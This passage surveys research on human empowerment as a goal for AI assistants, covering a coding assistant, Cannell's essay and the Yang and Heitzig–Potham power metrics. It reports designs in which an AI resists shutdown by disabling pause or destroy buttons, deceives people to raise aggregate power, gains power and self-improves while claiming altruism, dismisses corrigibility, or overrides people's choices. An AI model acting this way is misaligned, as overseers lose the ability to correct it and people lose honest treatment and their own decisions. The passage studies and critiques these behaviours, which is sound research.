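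$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}.$$

A threshold of $\eta = 0.32$ means that the combined probability of the tokens the assistant writes has to stay above about 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The combined probability is 85% for the first three and 42% for all four, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

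The method needs no human ratings, because the finished program already shows what came next. For training, the researchers used attempts by the language model Gemma 3 at 4,138 competition problems, so a model wrote the "human" code in these experiments.

The connection with empowerment is that typing something everyone could have predicted gives a person little influence over how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues express this as a bound:

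$$I(\ell^{\mathbf H}_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^{\mathbf H}_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\approx\; -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell^{\mathbf H}_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The left-hand side is the effective empowerment of the person's next token $\ell^{\mathbf H}_{n+1}$, meaning the information that token carries about the later text $\ell^+$. This cannot exceed the uncertainty about the token. The method estimates that uncertainty from the single token that actually came next, an estimate Ellis and colleagues call rough.

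When the bound is low, the person gives up little influence over the text by letting the assistant write the token. But this influence doesn't measure how much the choice matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict but matter little, while the choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to" may be 95% predictable and still determine whether the program works.

In a simulation, Gemma 3 acted as the programmer and could accept or reject each suggestion. Empower raised Gemma 3's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. Empower also did best on a metric that gives credit only for correct programs, with less credit the more tokens the programmer had to read or write.

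The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used a small Llama model. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the original model with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

| Result | Empower | Original model |
|---|---|---|
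| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of at least 14 choosing Empower would have been 1.5%, which is the reported p-value of 0.015. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms (p = 0.0002), but participants rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from either assistant. They accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the original model, which made many more. They also deleted fewer characters after accepting a suggestion from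 Empower, though its suggestions were about half as long.

The lay summary published with *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* at ICML in 2026 suggested that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting ones. The study's results fit that explanation, but people might equally have liked any assistant that interrupted them less. The study covered only competition problems. After a pilot study, the researchers also lowered the probability threshold to about 6%, so the assistant that people tried would have continued past the 50% token in the example above.

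Ellis and colleagues think the method could extend to agents that take an action whenever the person would predictably have taken it. An agent that is 95% sure which job offer someone will accept could accept it for them. The better such an agent could predict people's choices, the fewer decisions they would make themselves.

### Cannell's case for empowerment as the whole goal

These researchers use empowerment as a substitute for goals that an assistant can't find out. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a LessWrong essay, Jacob Cannell (2022) goes much further and argues that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." He reasons that people want different things and may want others in a thousand years, but health, wealth, knowledge and influence will help them get nearly anything they want.

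Cannell bases this on instrumental convergence. Let $V$ be what a person really values and $P$ the person's power. He claims that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, meaning that the person cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, the plan that maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t)$ becomes practically the same as the plan that maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t V(s_t)$. He expects this to hold for a wide class of values.

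The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't prove that much, because each agent in them eventually uses its options for its own goal. Suppose Ann has 100 euros that grow by 5% a year, has 50 years to live, and discounts enjoyment by 1% for each year of delay. If her enjoyment is proportional to what she spends, she should save until her last year and then spend about 1,090 euros. An AI whose only goal was to increase her wealth would also favor saving for the first 49 years, but it would have no reason to favor spending the money in the last year, when she gets all of her enjoyment.

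Cannell also thinks that an altruistic AI is hardly more difficult to build than a selfish one. Both need a model of the world that includes themselves and other agents, and a way to estimate empowerment. They differ in whose empowerment they maximise. Most objections that a human-empowering AI couldn't work therefore also apply to a self-empowering one.

Cannell accepts that the similarity is also a problem. An altruistic AI would start by gaining power and improving itself, because this would let it do more for people later, so developers might not be able to tell it from a selfish one by what it says and does. He hopes they could do so by testing AIs in sealed simulations and inspecting their internal workings. He sees no use for corrigibility if human empowerment is the right goal, although he allows that it might help in designs that mix empowerment with learned values.

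### What people want besides power

Cannell traced most human values back to empowerment. He argued that animals could not evolve to plan decades ahead for reproduction, so they evolved drives such as curiosity and the wish for status, which tend to increase their power. In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. He accepted Cannell's account as a possible history of those drives, but pointed out that people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it would make them more capable.

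Cannell replied that he had meant only the evolutionary history. This does not answer the objection, because an AI built to maximise empowerment would still pursue something different for people than what they want for themselves.

Another participant, Charlie Steiner, worried about how the AI would treat people's other goals. Pursuing a goal uses up power, so the AI would prefer people to want only power. He compared human values to rivers that start in different places and all end in the same ocean. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday or brainwashing a person into being hungrier for power. Either way the person has more resources from Tuesday on, and he didn't see how the formula would favour the first option. Cannell answered that a highly capable AI could create wealth more effectively by itself than by changing people,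 and that it would have to preserve their identity. He conceded that it might have a reason to make them more patient. His first point is a prediction about which method works better, and it would no longer protect people if brainwashing became easy.

Cannell conceded more about short-term wants. Given a choice between a good meal and 100 dollars more in the long run, an AI that maximises only a person's empowerment will always favour the money. He therefore limited his claim to the long-term part of what people value, which explains the word "almost" in the title. He proposed that the AI learn people's short-term wants directly, which he expects to be much easier to model. One critic doubted that anybody could say where the long term begins. An AI that looks only a little way ahead misses most of what empowerment should protect, while one that looks too far ahead never lets people spend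 their money.

Some people also want to give up options permanently. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' options might try to stop them from having the child. The critic in the discussion gave the further examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and pointed to the copilot that wouldn't land. Cannell replied that the lander game is too short to show convergence, and that a safe landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and the crew could live for years afterwards. This reply applies to a landing that leads to more options later, but not to people who want to settle in a remote place and never leave.

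A participant called JenniferRM raised the hardest case, someone who decides to die after 500 good years. Cannell agreed that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never want them to give up. He later argued that an ideally aligned AI would also prevent suicide. He gave the example of a happy man made suicidal by a brain tumour, whose earlier self would want others to save him. This is a good reason to treat the tumour, but it doesn't show that every wish to die comes from an illness. Another participant noted that several countries permit euthanasia. JenniferRM's objection also covers people who want only slightly less power. She argued that if they have to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get their way, the plan has already failed. Cannell answered that the AI would want to give people power over itself as well.

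Giving people more power also doesn't always help them. One reader of Cannell's essay imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box, encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action has an enormous and distinct effect, so the person has as much influence as possible but can't use it to get anything they want. The reader also noted that people may have good reasons to limit their own power. They may know that power would corrupt their values, or they may not want a typing error to be able to destroy the Sun.

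An AI that looks further ahead has more reason to prevent mistakes that reduce what people can do later. It has a reason to keep a gambler from losing his savings, for example, even if he asks for help placing the bet. But it has no such reason to prevent a mistake that makes someone more powerful. If a lawyer spends 20 years on a career she comes to regret, but gains money, knowledge and influence from it, a measure of her empowerment would count those years as a success.

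## Whose capabilities count when they conflict?

An AI that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. For example, if a manager's scheduling assistant keeps booking the only quiet meeting room, the manager can hold meetings whenever she likes, but her colleagues can't. A designer who makes human empowerment the goal therefore has to decide whose empowerment counts and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

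### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that serves one person, the user, in a space that the user shares with a bystander. They add up each person's effective empowerment over all the steps of an episode, with later steps counting for slightly less. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's total when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. An assistant that has learned policy $\pi_A$ causes a bystander disempowerment of

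$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy for the same assistant in the same place. If $D_B$ is above zero, the assistant disempowers the bystander, whether or not it knows anything about the bystander's goals.

The experiments measure disempowerment relative to an assistant that acts at random. Suppose a bystander would have 20 bits of empowerment with no assistant, 26 with a random one that happens to clear a path by pushing boxes, and 23 with the trained one. The trained assistant then counts as disempowering the bystander by 3 bits, even though the bystander is better off than with no assistant.

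Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it often enough takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. Suppose each such action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, and the assistant takes ten more of them than the reference assistant would. The bystander then loses at least 5 bits, and ends up with less empowerment than under the reference assistant unless the assistant's other effects restore 5 bits or more. The proof is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it locates the cause in the assistant's policy rather than in features of the environment such as a narrow doorway, which harms nobody until someone has a reason to block it.

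To find out how often this happens, the researchers generated 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander take the shortest route to their goals, and anyone who reaches a goal gets a new one elsewhere. Walls and boxes block the way, and the assistant can move the boxes. One assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither was rewarded for the bystander's empowerment. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

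| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants that could only push sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, an assistant that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

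Greater ability didn't always make things worse. Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it less often has to get in the bystander's way. The power to freeze people made a large difference only to the assistant that inferred goals. It may have frozen the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because it already estimated the user's empowerment as if everyone else moved at random.

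One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted both people equally and note that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. A sum also doesn't reflect how empowerment is distributed, so two people with 3 bits each get the same total as one with 5 bits and another with 1.

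### From goals to a population

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, looked for an objective that would let a robot serve many people without favouring the powerful. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived much of the objective's form from axioms. Their robot has a model of the world, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how someone with each goal would behave, including their habits and mistakes. It doesn't guess what a particular person wants. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Ann is at home.

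The calculation starts with how well person $h$ could reach each goal $g$ from state $s$:

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ without fulfilling } g,\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for each step it takes. If Ann is certain to get home in three steps and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, her capability for that goal is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

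Her individual power combines all the goals on her list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^\zeta.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, which favours goals that a person can reach reliably. Leaving aside discounting and goals already fulfilled, someone who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

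The last step combines the people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the aggregate favours the less powerful. The axioms allow any value above zero, and the 2025 paper chooses 1. With that value, two people called Ann and Ben give the following results:

| Ann's power | Ben's power | Total | Aggregate $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits | 2.00 |
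| 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 bits | 0.91 |
| 20 bits | 1 bit | 21 bits | 1.00 |
| 5 bits | 2 bits | 7 bits | 1.83 |

Giving Ann another 15 bits multiplies her options by more than 30,000 but raises the aggregate by less than 0.1, whereas giving Ben one more bit raises it by 0.92.

The axioms leave the formula for a single goal partly open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest version that fits. The axioms constrain the formula for individual power much more. If goals count separately and regardless of their labels, and unreachable goals make no difference, power has to depend on a sum over goals. If delaying every goal equally must not change which position ranks higher, and reliability is better than uncertainty, each term has to be a power of $C$ with an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unconnected settings add up.

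The formula for $P$ also depends on treating people alike and on ignoring anyone whose power is unlimited. Heitzig and Potham also need one of two ethical premises. The first is that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one always raises the aggregate, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. The second is that some losses are so great that no gain to one other person can make up for them. Each premise rules out the plain sum of bits that Yang and colleagues tried.

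The robot doesn't maximise $P$ at a single moment. It uses a long-term version. For each step $u$, let $d_u = 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}$, which is larger when people have less power. Then

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(d_t + \gamma_r d_{t+1} + \gamma_r^2 d_{t+2} + \dots\right)^{\rho}\right],$$

where $\gamma_r$ discounts the future, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ set how strongly it avoids uneven power over time and uncertainty. The axioms permit alternatives without this aversion, so here too the choice is an ethical one. The robot picks actions with a higher $L$ more often but not always, because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could sacrifice those completely.

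### How much inequality is too much?

Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last choice between two options. If Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, no gain for Ann can make up for reducing Ben to 0 bits. But the protection can fail when two other people gain. If three people have 1 bit each, the aggregate is −0.58. Reducing one of them to 0 bits and raising the other two to 3 bits each improves it to −0.32.

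The 2026 paper gives the general condition. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to $k$ others requires

$$k \le 2^\xi - 1.$$

For 1,000 others, $\xi$ has to be about 10, and for 8 billion it has to be about 33. At such a high value, the aggregate depends almost entirely on the least powerful people. A designer who wants to protect every individual in a large population therefore has to accept that very small gains for the worst off outweigh enormous gains for everybody else.

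Equal power also doesn't always mean equal resources. Suppose half of some resource gives a person a quarter of a bit of power and all of it gives 1 bit. With $\xi = 1$, the aggregate is higher if one of two people gets everything. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot prefers an equal split when power grows in proportion to resources or more slowly, as it might with money that people spend on independent choices.

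### Attainable goals and channel capacity

Individual power depends on whether people can get what they are trying to get, whereas empowerment is a channel capacity. In a one-step choice where every outcome is a possible goal and the person makes no mistakes, power with $\zeta = 1$ is at least as large as empowerment. For the robot whose faulty wiring swaps left and right 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits. A person in the same position would have a 90% chance of reaching whichever side they wanted, which gives a power of $\log_2 1.8 \approx 0.85$ bits.

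The measures can rank policies in opposite orders when only some outcomes are goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot policy gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals and blocks everything else. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so empowerment is $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits, but no goal is attainable. The other policy freezes the switches and makes all four goals attainable, but empowerment is only 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the first policy.

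Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider an interface that swaps the results of a person's commands, so that asking for tea always brings coffee and vice versa. An observer can still tell from the drink what the person wanted, so the mutual information is unchanged. But the person loses the power to get the drink they want, at least until they learn about the swap. This favours measuring attainable goals, but the researchers don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

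### Orders, buttons and deception

The robot has a reason to follow orders because it is concerned with which goals people can attain. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B done and has two buttons. If the robot has promised which button does what, a person who makes no mistakes can get either task done and has 1 bit of power. If the robot does A whichever button is pressed, the person has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but hasn't said how, the person can only guess, which gives −1 bit when $\zeta = 2$. The robot therefore does best by promising in advance what each button does.

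The robot also has a reason to check an order before carrying it out. In one example, a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for the task they want is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers disagree, this rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. This calculation counts only present power. A robot that also counted future power would wait longer, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts.

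Human error also limits how many options the robot offers. For a person whose choices follow a standard model of imperfect rationality with parameter $\beta_h$, the best number is about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, which is 19 when $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but someone facing 19 options would pick the one they want only about 53% of the time. With five options they would pick it 83% of the time, yet the formula assigns them less power.

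Heitzig and Potham describe the robot as corrigible, but it accepts correction only within limits. They consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives. In one simulation, a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it is below about one in 11 at each opportunity, so people who often want to stop the robot are the most likely to find the button disabled.

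The robot may also deceive people to increase their aggregate power. In an example from the 2025 paper, each of two people can cooperate or defect. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one defects and is certain to get what they want, while the other cooperates and has a one in three chance. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a 75% chance. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the deception raises the aggregate from −3.32 to −1.83. Heitzig and Potham think the deception might be justified for this reason, and suggest that designers who disagree could add a penalty for false beliefs.

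Most of these results come from small models that Heitzig and Potham solved mathematically. In the one learning experiment, a robot shared a grid with a single person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment couldn't test how the robot distributes power among people because it included only one person. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find flaws. They warn in particular that a robot could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model in which people have more power than they do.

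### Which goals, and which people?

As in the comparison between the workshop and the library, the result depends on the designer's list of goals. For example, listing each of a park's 16 benches as a separate goal makes access to the park worth 4 bits instead of none. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest making every state of the world a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list. But then the result depends on how finely the world model distinguishes states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising this kind of power could game the choice of goals.

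The axioms allow hurting Ben to be one of Ann's goals, and the requirement to ignore labels gives it the same weight as any other goal. Ben is protected only because an injury reduces his own power. Suppose both can reach eight goals, so each has 3 bits, and the robot could give Ann a weapon that adds hurting Ben as a ninth. If the robot considers Ann's nine goals equally likely, there is a one in nine chance that she will use the weapon and reduce Ben to 0 bits. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, the aggregate just after she acts falls from 2 to 1.58, so the robot doesn't give her the weapon. Heitzig and Potham likewise expect the robot to be very reluctant to provide the means to harm others, though they haven't analysed this case formally.

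The protection depends on harm making people less capable. Suppose the robot could instead give Ann a device that causes Ben constant pain without stopping him from doing anything. If none of Ben's eight goals involves pain, his power stays at 3 bits, Ann's rises to 3.17, and the aggregate rises to 2.08, so under this objective the robot should hand over the device. A designer can prevent this by adding freedom from pain to Ben's goals or by removing cruelty from Ann's, but either change requires a moral judgement about what people should be able to do. Heitzig and Potham also consider weighting goals by how likely a person is to have them. That would make things worse here, because the ability to hurt Ben would count for more if Ann was known to want to hurt him.

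The formula also depends on who belongs to the population. Every person with finite power adds a term to the sum, which lowers the aggregate. Two people with 3 bits each give an aggregate of 2, but four such people give 1, although nobody has lost power. A robot that recalculated the aggregate whenever the population changed would have a reason to prevent births.

Deaths are a more serious problem. Suppose Ann has 5 bits and Ben has 1, so the aggregate is 0.91. When Ben dies, the aggregate falls to −0.04 if he stays in the sum with 0 bits, but rises to 5 if he drops out. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, so the robot gains nothing by removing someone from the count. They expect difficulties with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when a robot operates on a very large scale. A robot that works for several generations can't use a list of people fixed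 at the start, and the rule for adding new people would determine whether it has a reason to welcome them.
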